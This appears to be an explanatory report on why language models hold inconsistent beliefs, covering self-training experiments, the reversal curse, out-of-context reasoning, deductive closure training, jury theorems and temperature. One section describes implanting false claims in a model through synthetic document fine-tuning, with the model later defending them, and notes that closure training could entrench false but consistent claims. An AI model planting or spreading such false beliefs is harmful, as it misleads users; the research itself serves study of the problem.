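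Averaging can also make numerical estimates inconsistent with each other. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total is the product of the other two figures. The experts' average estimates are €103,000 per worker, 30 million workers and a total of about €3,016 billion, but multiplying the first two averages gives €3,090 billion. Medians have the same problem, since the median output per worker and the median workforce imply a total of €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion. A model that learned a typical value for each quantity separately could have the same mismatch, even though the figures were consistent within every text it learned from.

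### Testing probabilistic coherence directly

The 2023 follow-up applied probability's own standards. Betz and Richardson trained 60 models on new societies of 15 authors, with common rankings that covered between 5% and 75% of the players. They ran four main tests:

- The degrees of belief in a sentence and its negation should add up to 1. The models passed this test from the start. It was an easy one, because the experimenters read both values from the same gap, and the values will add up to 1 as long as the model gives almost no probability to anything except R and S.
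- The order of two earlier sentences should not affect the degree of belief in a third. The models did poorly on this.
- The probability that two sentences are both true should be the same whichever of them one considers first. The models did poorly here as well.
- A sentence that has just appeared in the text should be certain. The models failed this test, but their training texts almost never repeated a sentence, so the failure may come from the unfamiliar format.

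Voting does not easily explain the poor results on the second and third tests. In the three-author example, the probability that A is taller than B is 2/3, and half of the authors who think so also think B is taller than C, so the probability of both is 1/3. Starting with B and C instead also gives 1/3. A model that had learned the exact mixture of authors would pass, so some of these models' incoherence must have come from imperfect learning.

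The follow-up also counted transitivity violations, but used a different rule, which required the degree of belief in a conclusion to be at least the product of the degrees of belief in its two premises. Some models violated this rule in more than 15% of cases. The three-author example also violates it, since the probabilities of "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C" multiply to 4/9, while "A is taller than C" has a probability of only 1/3. Probability theory requires the conclusion to have a probability of at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1, or 1/3, which it does. Betz and Richardson state that their rule is an additional requirement and not a law of probability. Their transitivity figures are therefore open to the same objection as those of the 2022 experiment, but their tests of order and multiplication are not.

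### Training a model on its own conclusions

In both studies the experimenters then tried to make the models more consistent. Their method is a simple form of reflective equilibrium, an idea that the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls developed to explain how people can justify their principles. A person compares her judgments and principles with one another, revises whichever fit badly, and continues until they support each other. Betz and Richardson reduce this to a series of small revisions, each prompted by a logical check on a few beliefs. They gave each of the 120 models from the 2022 societies four separate runs of 600 steps. Each step went as follows:

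1. The procedure drew 200 prompts from sentences that the model strongly believed.
2. The model wrote five continuations of each prompt, and the software scored them by how probable the model found them.
3. The procedure kept sentences from texts with at least six well-formed sentences and a score in the top 15%.
4. It hid the relation, R or S, in each of these sentences.
5. The model trained on filling the gaps with the relations it had written itself.

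The pressure toward consistency came from the form of the training texts, not from an outside program that labeled sentences as consistent. The authors often wrote short arguments, and the models learned to write them too. Most sentences in the models' texts had no logical connection to earlier ones, but far more followed from earlier sentences than contradicted them. Sometimes a model wrote a sentence to which it gave a low degree of belief when asked about that sentence alone.

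In the three-author example, a model prompted with "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C" may continue with "A is taller than C". Without that prompt, the model gives the sentence a probability of only 1/3. Training on the sentence raises that probability, which lowers the model's belief that C is taller than A and weakens the circle.

The method reduced inconsistency considerably. Among models trained on 15 authors with high diversity and limited reach, the share of violated constraints fell from roughly 15% to less than 4%, and the average size of the violations also fell. The improvement was generally larger when authors disagreed more, when their reach was limited and when the model started out very inconsistent. As a baseline, Betz and Richardson ran the same loop with texts from the original corpus instead of the model's own. This produced no comparable improvement, so extra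 training alone cannot explain the result.

Over-confident models quickly became less decided, often to the point of under-confidence, and then grew more decided again. Under-confident models became steadily more decided. In some cases the final beliefs were more extreme than the authors' vote ratios. Betz and Richardson suggest that such a model may be justified because it has consolidated its beliefs. That is reasonable where a model has worked out something its authors implied but never wrote, but harder to accept where the authors simply disagree, because the model received no new information about the players. In the three-author example, the model could not work out which author is right by reasoning.

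Changes in belief slowed during each run, and the models seemed to settle. Their confidence fell at first and then rose, so they did not become consistent just by moving every degree of belief to one half, which would satisfy every transitivity constraint but leave them with no opinions.

Among models trained on 25 authors, those whose authors disagreed more improved by a larger proportion and finished with a lower violation rate than those whose authors agreed more, contrary to what the initial violation rates would suggest. Betz and Richardson explain this by separating facts from patterns of argument. Disagreement makes individual comparisons harder to memorize, but every author argues by the same rules, so a model can still learn to draw conclusions. They add, more tentatively, that disagreement may even help it learn this, because when authors draw opposite conclusions by the same kind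 of argument, the form of the argument is more dependable than any particular conclusion.

The follow-up used a similar loop of 300 steps, but added four sentences from the original corpus for every ten that the model had written. Self-training again reduced transitivity violations, and it also improved results on the tests of order and multiplication, which are standards that probability theory recognizes. Entailment improved less. When the earlier text logically implied a sentence, the models should have been certain of it, but on average they remained well short of certainty even after self-training. Before self-training, most of the shortfall came from sentences that the models strongly disbelieved when asked about them alone. The premises nearly always raised the model's belief, but often not enough to overcome its initial view.

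### Whose view the repair drops

A model with a circular set of beliefs can become consistent only by giving up at least one of them or by having no opinion. In the three-author example, reversing "C is taller than A" gives the model Author 1's complete ranking. Reversing "A is taller than B" gives it Author 2's, and reversing "B is taller than C" gives it Author 3's. In each case, the model agrees with one author about everything and contradicts the other two on the belief it reversed.

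The example is symmetrical, so chance would decide among the three outcomes. With unequal groups, the procedure probably favors one of them. Suppose 40% of authors share Author 1's ranking, 35% share Author 2's and 25% share Author 3's. Then 65% consider A taller than B, 75% consider B taller than C and 60% consider C taller than A. Because the procedure takes its prompts from strong beliefs, the model will more often start from the 75% and 65% majorities and infer that A is taller than C. It would then have the largest group's ranking, even though 60% of authors consider C taller than A.

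We don't know whether the trained models behaved like this. Betz and Richardson measured how far each model moved from its initial beliefs, but not which authors' judgments it abandoned. They could find out by comparing the model's final beliefs with each author's ranking. They could also compare the four runs of a single model to see whether they ended with the same beliefs. If they did not, the surviving view would depend partly on which sentences happened to come up first.

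Even a better procedure would have to make this choice, though it could do so more openly. As *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014) notes, many impossibility results show that, under plausible conditions, no method of combining consistent individual judgments can guarantee a consistent group judgment. Any method that does guarantee one must relax at least one of those conditions. Self-training relaxes the condition that a question should be settled only by what people think about that question. After it, the model's belief about A and C depends partly on what the authors wrote about B. This may be sensible when the authors' views on B are well founded, but it can also hide that most of them disagreed with the result, which makes the model less pluralistic.

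### Why a coherent model can be wrong

Every belief in a consistent set can be false. The 200 tennis players can be ranked in 200! ways (200 × 199 × 198 and so on down to 1), all of which are consistent and at most one of which is correct. The simulated societies had no correct ranking, so the experiments could not test whether self-training brings a model closer to the truth. Betz and Richardson list this among their study's limits and suggest adding a correct ranking to the design.

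Repairing the inconsistency can even make the model's beliefs less accurate. Suppose Author 1 is right that A is taller than B and B is taller than C. The circular model then has two true beliefs and one false one. If it drops "C is taller than A", all its beliefs will be true. If it drops "A is taller than B" instead, it will be consistent, but only its belief about B and C will be true.

The squared-distance score that Hofweber and colleagues borrowed from Joyce gives a similar result for degrees of belief. If exactly one of the three authors is right, the pooled probabilities of 2/3 have a squared distance from the truth of 0.67, whichever author it is. Adopting one author's ranking with complete confidence scores 0 if she is right and 2 if she is not. If each author is equally likely to be right, this averages 1.33, twice as bad as keeping the pooled probabilities. Joyce's argument gives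 a model no reason to abandon beliefs that are already coherent, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular repair of incoherent beliefs will bring them closer to the truth.

The follow-up shows how readily a self-trained model can adjust its beliefs to a new claim. Betz and Richardson took models that had already trained on their own texts and introduced a sentence that contradicted the ranking all the authors shared. In one version, they put the sentence into a fifth of the prompts and continued the self-training. The models came to believe it fully. Their related beliefs also moved partly toward what they had previously believed when the sentence appeared earlier in the text. The models did not do significantly worse on the tests of probabilistic coherence.

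When the experimenters trained the models on the new sentence, alone or together with old beliefs, the models adopted it but became highly inconsistent. So it was self-training that let them adopt the claim without becoming inconsistent. This would be valuable if the claim corrected a mistake that every author had made. But the procedure couldn't check whether the claim was true, and a false one would have spread through the model's beliefs just as easily.

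### From the artificial language to English

Betz and Richardson introduce the problem with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model from 2019, whose answers placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. These answers form the same kind of circle as the three-author example, but disagreement among authors is an unlikely cause. A discursive dilemma could arise only if most of the texts comparing Paris and Warsaw placed Paris farther north, and Paris is more than three degrees of latitude south of Warsaw. More likely, the model failed to learn the geography or responded to the form of the sentence.

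Their other example is Delphi, a model built to give moral judgments. Its answers were that it is wrong to hurt a cat to save a dog, wrong to hurt the dog to save the cat, and wrong to let both die. Disagreement among the public is a more plausible explanation here, but a single person could also hold all three views and consider the situation tragic, so it is not clear that the answers are inconsistent.

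A model trained on English can also pick up inconsistency from individual authors, who are not all as logical as the simulated ones. *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that more advanced language models reasoned better overall, but that their remaining errors increasingly resembled predictable human fallacies. (This Richardson is not Betz's co-author.) The models may learn these fallacies from people who commit them. A model could then contradict itself after learning from a single careless author, with no voting involved. The same model may also suffer from discursive dilemmas, so a contradiction in its answers is weak evidence for either problem.

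Researchers would need access to a model's training text to distinguish the voting explanation from fallacies and gaps in knowledge. They could look for three connected claims on which the text has circular majorities, and compare the model's answers on these claims with its answers on similar claims where the majorities are consistent. Unlike the other two explanations, the voting explanation predicts that contradictions will appear mainly in the circular cases, and it predicts which side the model will take on each claim.

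The repair still needs to be tested in natural language. Betz and Richardson suggest starting with models trained from scratch on a limited part of English, such as reasoning about causes in a small physical setting. They warn that synonyms, words with several meanings, and contexts such as "she believes that" might prevent a model from becoming as consistent as it did in the artificial language. An argument that a model generates in English may also use a word in one sense in a premise and in another in the conclusion, and training on such arguments would reinforce the model's mistakes.

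## Reach and inferential closure: what authors believe but do not write

In the three-author example, disagreement caused the contradictions. A corpus can also be incoherent when its authors agree about everything, because people leave much of what they believe unwritten. Someone who writes that a town is in Bavaria seldom adds that it is in Germany, since readers can infer that. A model trained on the text has to make the same inference, or it will lack a belief that the author held.

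### What an author can write

In the simulated societies, an author can write down a comparison only if the two players are fewer places apart in her ranking than her reach. Betz and Richardson give an example author who ranks the players 2, 4, 10, 1, 7, 8, 9, 6, 5, from tallest to shortest. Players 1 and 7 are one place apart in this ranking, and 1 and 6 are four places apart. With a reach of 3, she can write that 1 is taller than 7 but not that 1 is taller than 6, although she believes both.

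Reach here does not mean the size of a writer's audience, as it would in everyday speech. Limited reach also differs from ignorance. A reader can infer the same author's belief that player 1 is taller than player 6, because she can write that 1 is taller than 8 and that 8 is taller than 6, but no reader could infer an opinion about player 3, because she has none.

A set of statements is inferentially closed if it contains everything that follows logically from its members. Each simulated author's beliefs are closed, but limited reach can leave gaps in what she writes. An author who ranks all 200 players and has a reach of 50 can write only 8,575 of her 19,900 comparisons, or 43%. Each of the others follows from a chain of at most five of these, even the comparison between the tallest and shortest players, who are 199 places apart.

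### Incoherence without disagreement

Suppose every author believes that A is taller than B and B is taller than C, but writes only comparisons of neighbors in the ranking:

| | Authors who believe it | Authors who can write it | Vote ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A taller than B | all | all | 1 |
| B taller than C | all | all | 1 |
| A taller than C | all | none | 0.5 |

The last vote ratio is 0.5 because each silent author counts as one half. Probability theory requires the conclusion to have a probability of at least 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the vote ratios are incoherent even though no author disagreed or reasoned badly. The three-author example violated only the stricter transitivity constraint, but this one also violates the ordinary rules of probability. If the vote ratio counted what authors believe instead of what they can write, all three values would be 1.

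A model that matches frequencies has no frequency to match here, because the corpus never compares A and C. The training score doesn't directly penalize any answer about which is taller, so the model might infer that A is taller, remain undecided, or become confident that C is taller.

### Better memory and worse coherence

In the simulated societies, limited reach brought the models closer to the vote ratio on sentences that most authors could write (with 25 authors, the deviation was 0.010 instead of 0.018), but it also made the models more incoherent.

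The two results are compatible because the first concerns single sentences and the second concerns groups of three. An author who ranks all 200 players with a reach of 50 can write 43% of her comparisons, but she can write all three comparisons for only about 15% of the possible groups of three players. Limited reach also made the fit worse for sentences that fewer authors spoke about. When between one third and two thirds of 25 authors spoke about a sentence, the deviation was 0.067, compared with 0.038 with unlimited reach.

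Self-training can supply the missing comparisons, because the model trains on conclusions that no author wrote. This would explain why self-training helped more when reach was limited.

The models may have drawn some of these inferences during pre-training, since they were typically confident even about comparisons that no author could write. But a large deviation from the vote ratio doesn't show whether they did. In the unanimous example, a model certain that A is taller than C and a model certain of the opposite both differ from the vote ratio by 0.5, while one that gives both answers equal probability matches it exactly. Deviations were also large with unlimited reach, where authors who didn't write about a pair had no opinion about it, so there was no unwritten belief for the model to recover.

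The societies that Betz and Richardson created would allow a better test. In some of them, authors with a reach of 50 shared a ranking of 150 players. At least 5,050 pairs of those players are 50 or more places apart in every author's ranking, so the authors all agree about these pairs but can't write about them. If the models usually rank these pairs as the authors do, they have recovered unwritten beliefs. They could have done this by chaining comparisons or by learning that some players usually appear as the taller of two.

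### The reversal curse

Researchers have mostly studied missing inferences in English by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. The simplest inference they have tested is a reversal. A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can do the same with invented people, since the models could not have learned about them beforehand.

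"The Reversal Curse" fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that put a description before a name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and on 30 that put the name first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. When given a description and asked for the name, the largest model answered correctly 96.7% of the time for the description-first facts. For the name-first facts, it scored close to zero and gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Training on a third set of facts in both orders did not help the model reverse the others.

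Next-token prediction may explain this. The sentence about Hawthorne trains the model to produce his name after the description, but does not directly train it to produce the description after his name. In the simulated societies, the training text covered both directions, because authors wrote both "2 is taller than 9" and "9 is shorter than 2".

Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it could name the child only 33% of the time. Texts about Tom Cruise sometimes mention his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but few texts start with her and go on to mention him. The researchers could not inspect GPT-4's training text, and its developers may have trained it to withhold personal information. The researchers therefore also tested Llama-1 models without such training and found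 the same asymmetry.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are old models, but more training text alone does not remove the cause. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens because most facts are rare. A rare fact may be stated in only one direction, however large the corpus.

A test of reversal must also use statements that can be reversed. "Every eagle is a bird" does not imply that every bird is an eagle. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the task by pairing each relation with its inverse, such as "is the mother of" and "is a child of". Masked diffusion models, which learn by filling in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one, show less of the curse, so it depends partly on the training method.

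Whether a model learns what its training text implies also depends on what else the corpus contains. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the invented celebrities, and again the model could answer almost none of the reversed questions. When they instead put all the training sentences in the prompt, it answered nearly every one correctly. The model could therefore draw the inference when the sentences were in its prompt, but fine-tuning on them had not taught it the conclusion.

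Lampinen and colleagues then wrote 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with made-up words. Here fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. They suggest that related facts also helped the model reach the answer. A model that has read "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" may come to associate eagles with birds in either direction, even if it doesn't deduce the link. The hardest questions were about categories for which the articles gave only one fact, and putting the articles in the prompt hardly helped with those.

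The same caution applies to arguments with two premises, which are closer to the comparison of A and C. Fine-tuned models did better than chance on these, but a model that has often seen "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may continue with "All X include Z" just because the words fit a familiar pattern. If "some" replaces "all", the same pattern produces an invalid argument.

### Combining facts from different texts

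Out-of-context reasoning is a model's use of facts it learned in training that do not appear in its prompt. The early experiments differ in how much the model has to infer. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts that Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model in 2023 on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. When later prompted as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) used training examples that each gave only partial information about a concept, and models could still work out the concept and apply it to new tasks. For example, each text might give an unnamed city's distance from a different known city. Several distances together can identify the city, even though each one alone fits many cities.

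These results show that models can combine facts from different texts, but not that they do so reliably. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) asked models to infer a chatbot's name from its behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on descriptions of three chatbots named Pangolin, Albatross and Axolotl, without any examples of the chatbots' replies. Albatross was described as giving wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, and Axolotl as using words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed each model a conversation in which it appeared to have already replied in one of these ways, and asked for its name.

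Only GPT-4o succeeded, and only with Pangolin. After replies full of words beginning with vowels, GPT-4o was less likely to call itself Axolotl than it had been with no examples. The models described the behavior more accurately than they named the chatbot, but the behavior was visible in the conversation. In a second experiment, GPT-4o took up Axolotl's habit more readily in later training if it had first trained on descriptions of the chatbots.

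Models can also draw conclusions that no author would accept. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models and traced both correct and false conclusions to the same tendency to associate ideas that occur together. Suppose a corpus describes several people who live in Lyon, speak French and play chess. A model that then learns that Ben lives in Lyon may reasonably conclude that he speaks French, but it may also conclude, without good reason, that he plays chess. The corpus presents both associations in the same way, so distinguishing them requires knowledge of the world.

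Fine-tuning can have effects far beyond the subject of the training text. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews experiments by Betley and colleagues in which training on 19th-century bird names led a model to behave as though it lived in the 19th century. A list of bird names doesn't logically imply this. The model acquired more than the text contained, but inferential closure would require it to acquire the beliefs that follow from the text.

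### Whether an implanted fact spreads

If a model fully absorbs a new claim, its related beliefs should change too. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning. Another model wrote 40,000 varied documents that treated the claim as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the Llama model trained on these along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

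The researchers then tested the claim's effects without asking about it directly:

- In practical tasks, the model might have to write the software for a smart oven.
- Questions about consequences covered subjects such as heat safety in commercial bakeries.
- Rough numerical estimates included a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens, which wear out differently at higher temperatures.

In all three tests, the model usually answered as if the implanted claim were true, except when the claim was obviously false. A rival method, which edits particular facts directly in a model's parameters, failed to spread them this way. The effects sometimes reached questions several steps removed from the claim. For example, a model that had learned a false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

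Some of this spread may have come from the documents rather than the model's reasoning. Each set of documents was based on a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, including its background and possible consequences, so the documents may have included some of the effects of hotter ovens that the researchers later asked about. Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs generalized less when the model was trained on paraphrases of the description than when it was trained on varied documents. This is consistent with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that facts spread better when the surrounding text covered them from several angles. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could remove every mention of one consequence from the documents and test the model on it.

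A belief that spreads can still be inconsistent with others. The model with the false law of gravity, in which the force falls with the cube of the distance instead of the square, used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. By this report's working definition of belief, the model believed the law when asked one way and disbelieved it when asked another.

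### Adding the missing statements

If models do not reliably draw conclusions while they train, developers can add the conclusions to the training text. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training documents and write out reversals and other inferences, then added these to the fine-tuning data. On the invented celebrities, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to about the level the model achieved with the documents in its prompt.

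Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, developed a more general procedure. They aim for a model that is complete, meaning that if it gives a statement a high probability, it also gives a high probability to whatever that statement implies. They also want it to be coherent, so that the statements it gives a high probability are compatible with each other. The procedure has four steps:

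1. It starts from a seed statement, which may come from a trusted source or from the model itself.
2. The model writes further statements that the seed implies and others that contradict it.
3. The model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The procedure then picks the most probable combination of true and false labels in which a true seed makes its implications true and its contradictions false.
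4. The model trains on the statements that received the label "true".

They tested the procedure on Llama-2-7B, using the same kinds of reversal as Berglund and colleagues. After training on sentences that named a celebrity's parent, the model could name the celebrity when given the parent in 2.2% of cases with ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3% with the new procedure. Accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. On the other two sets of reversals, accuracy improved less, to 10.7% and 15.7%, so the procedure did not remove the reversal curse.

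With no outside information, the procedure raised the model's accuracy in judging factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5%. In a separate test with pairs of similar claims, only one of which was true, the model accepted both claims in 19.2% of pairs, down from 34.4%. When the researchers left out the consistency check in step 3, accuracy on the first test reached only 77.5%, so some of the gain came from comparing related statements and not just from extra training.

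*Logically Consistent Language Models via Neurosymbolic Integration* changes the training score instead of the training text. It rewards a model for giving more probability to combinations of beliefs that obey stated logical rules. In the unanimous example, the rule of transitivity would push a model that is certain of the two written comparisons to accept the third. This avoids writing out every conclusion, but someone has to state the rules beforehand.

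When authors disagree, adding the logical consequences of the majority views can make the corpus worse. In the three-author example, the majority views form a circle, so they imply that A is taller than herself. If developers instead completed each author's texts separately, every author would contribute a full and consistent ranking, and the average of such rankings is probabilistically coherent. For the authors who agreed about A, B and C, completing their texts would change the third vote ratio from 0.5 to 1.

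### How closure can entrench a false claim

Adding conclusions spreads whatever the original statements contain, including mistakes. Suppose a town's railway station opened in 1900 and its bridge in 1910, but a source wrongly dates the bridge to 1890. A model gives the following probabilities to three statements before any further training:

- The bridge opened in 1890: 0.6.
- The bridge is older than the station, which follows from the false date: 0.3.
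- The bridge opened in 1910, which contradicts it: 0.7.

If Deductive Closure Training starts from the false date, 1890, without treating it as trusted, it compares the scores for accepting and rejecting that date. Accepting 1890 requires accepting that the bridge is older and rejecting 1910, which scores 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054. The best combination that rejects 1890 scores 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196, so the procedure drops the false date and trains the model on the correct one.

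If the developers trust the source, however, the procedure treats the false date as true. It discards the statement about 1910 because that contradicts the seed, and trains the model on 1890 and on the claim that the bridge is older than the station. Suppose this raises the probability of the second statement to 0.8 and lowers that of the third to 0.3. Even if the probability of the false date stays at 0.6, accepting it now scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.336, while the best alternative scores 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.224. A later check without a trusted source would keep the error, because the model now assigns a high probability to one of the false date's consequences. Akyürek and colleagues warn that people could use their method to train models toward false but logically consistent claims.

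Such an error may also be harder to correct. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took true facts that models answered correctly every time and tested them again with misleading material in the prompt, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer. In a preliminary test of 995 such facts, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In another test, on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points for the facts whose related facts the model answered best, and by 28.8 points for those whose related facts it answered worst. Widely discussed facts may be both better connected to other facts and easier for a model to retain, so the connections need not be the whole cause of the difference.

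Slocum and colleagues tested false beliefs more directly. Most of the claims they implanted through varied documents survived four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out the contradictions. The trained model often defended a false claim with supporting details from the documents. Correcting the bridge's date therefore also requires correcting the claim that it is older than the station, which could otherwise lead the model back to 1890.

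## Scattered errors and shared errors

A wrong date for the bridge does more damage when many sources give the same one. Suppose 30% of the texts that mention the bridge correctly date it to 1910, and the other 70% are wrong. In one corpus, the wrong texts are split evenly among seven different years, so each wrong year appears in 10% of all the texts. In another corpus, all the wrong texts give 1890.

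Authors give the correct answer, 1910, 30% of the time in both corpora, so a model that matches frequencies gives it a probability of 0.3 in both. But 1910 is the most frequent answer only in the corpus where the other 70% is split among seven errors. In the other corpus, the whole 70% is a single error, 1890, which is therefore the most frequent answer. Scattered errors are false answers that differ unpredictably from one case to the next. A shared error is one false answer, or one false rule, that texts repeat consistently.

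The amount of disagreement doesn't capture this difference. Two texts drawn at random give the same date 16% of the time in the corpus with scattered errors and 58% of the time in the corpus with the shared error. The correct date is the most frequent one only in the first corpus, where texts disagree more. But if 70% of texts gave 1910 and 30% gave 1890, two texts would also agree 58% of the time, and the most frequent date would be correct.

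### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical argument for trusting the most common answer comes from Condorcet, who published it in 1785, the same year as his voting paradox. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two premises:

- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether any other voter is right.
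- Competence: every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

If three authors are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. This rises to 68.3% with five authors, 84.6% with 25 and about 98% with 101. If each author is right only 40% of the time, adding authors makes the majority less accurate, and the majority of 101 authors is right about 2% of the time.

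When a question has more than two possible answers, as the date of a bridge does, the most common answer becomes reliable in large groups if each voter is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. Christian List and Robert Goodin proved this in 2001. The correct answer does not need majority support. If 100 authors independently give the right year with probability 0.3 and each of seven wrong years with probability 0.1, the right year is the most common answer more than 99% of the time. If they instead give the wrong year 1890 with probability 0.7, adding authors makes 1890 more likely to be the most common answer.

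For numerical questions, authors can do well collectively even if hardly anyone is exactly right. Dietrich and List cite Francis Galton's 1907 report on about 800 people who guessed the weight of an ox at a country fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Dietrich and List prove that the median becomes steadily more reliable as the group grows if members judge independently, have the same pattern of errors, and are each less than 50% likely to guess too high and less than 50% likely to guess too low. They call these assumptions very unrealistic. A language model that always gives its most probable answer also gives the most common guess rather than the median, and that guess might be a round number that many people happened to choose.

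### When authors are not independent

Voters can be correlated even if they never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several common causes, including shared evidence, shared concepts and shared methods. Two historians who have never met may both misdate the bridge because they consulted the same faulty map.

Statisticians measure the loss with an effective sample size. If *n* authors each have the same chance of being right, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the share who are right varies as much from question to question as it would among

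*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent authors. With 100 authors and a correlation of 0.2, this is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. So 100 authors carry roughly the information of five independent ones, whose majority would be right 68% of the time. Adding 900 more authors with the same correlation raises the figure only to 4.98, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5.

The formula describes variation in the vote, which does not fully determine how often the majority is right. The cause of the correlation also matters. Suppose all the authors copy a single colleague on one question in five and judge independently on the rest. The correlation is again 0.2, but with 101 authors the majority is right about 90% of the time, because the copying affects only some questions.

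Misleading evidence limits the accuracy of any group that relies on it. Suppose the available evidence supports the right answer on 80% of questions and a wrong answer on the other 20%. Each author is right two thirds of the time on the first set and one third of the time on the second, which makes each author right 60% of the time overall. As the group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right on the first set and wrong on the second, so its accuracy approaches 80% instead of 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general version of this result and treats it as more realistic than Condorcet's conclusion.

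An article and its copy have a correlation of 1, which is the extreme case. Suppose 60 news sites reprint one agency report giving Monday as the date of a fire, while 40 reporters who each checked for themselves say it happened on Tuesday. A model that matches frequencies gives Monday a probability of 0.6, although 40 of the 41 independent sources support Tuesday. By the formula above, using the average correlation between pairs of texts, these 100 texts carry the information of fewer than three independent reports. Deleting the duplicates would restore the reporters' majority, but software that searches for identical passages can miss a copy that an editor has reworded. Propaganda and model-written text can create the same problem on a much larger scale.

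### Temperature and the majority answer

Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a program favors a model's more probable answers when it picks one. At temperature *T*, the program raises each answer's probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the limit as the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most probable answer, which is called greedy decoding.

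The table gives the chance of the majority answer in the 60/40 case and the chance of the correct date of the bridge in the other two cases.

| Temperature | Majority answer, 60/40 split | Correct date, seven scattered errors | Correct date, one shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 56% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 97% | 1% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes a model give its preferred answer more consistently, even when the preference is slight. This helps if authors' errors are scattered and does harm if most authors share the same error.

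Real models output tokens, and authors can express the same view in different words. Suppose 60% of texts describe the painting as a forgery, a third of them using the word "forged", a third "fake" and a third "counterfeit". Each of these words then has a probability of 0.2, and "genuine" has 0.4. Greedy decoding will produce "genuine", the minority view, because the majority view's probability is split among three words.

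### Models that outperform their authors

If low temperature acts as a vote, a model could give better answers than any of the authors it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess. They defined transcendence as scoring higher on average than the best single expert in the training data.

They proved that a model cannot outperform its best expert at a temperature of 1 if all its experts are equally likely to answer every question. The model's answers are then a random mixture of the experts' answers, so its expected score is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's score. Lowering the temperature makes it possible for the model to outperform them all if their errors are scattered. A single expert can be enough, because the best move is also the most common one when one expert makes random mistakes.

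The researchers trained models of 50 million parameters on games from the chess site Lichess, with separate models for games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. The models received the moves and the result of each game, but no rules, no picture of the board and no player ratings. The researchers then estimated the models' own ratings from games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its data.

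Lower temperature helped mainly in a few positions. In games played by the model trained on the weakest players, it raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. We would expect this if weak players usually play sensibly and blunder at different moments.

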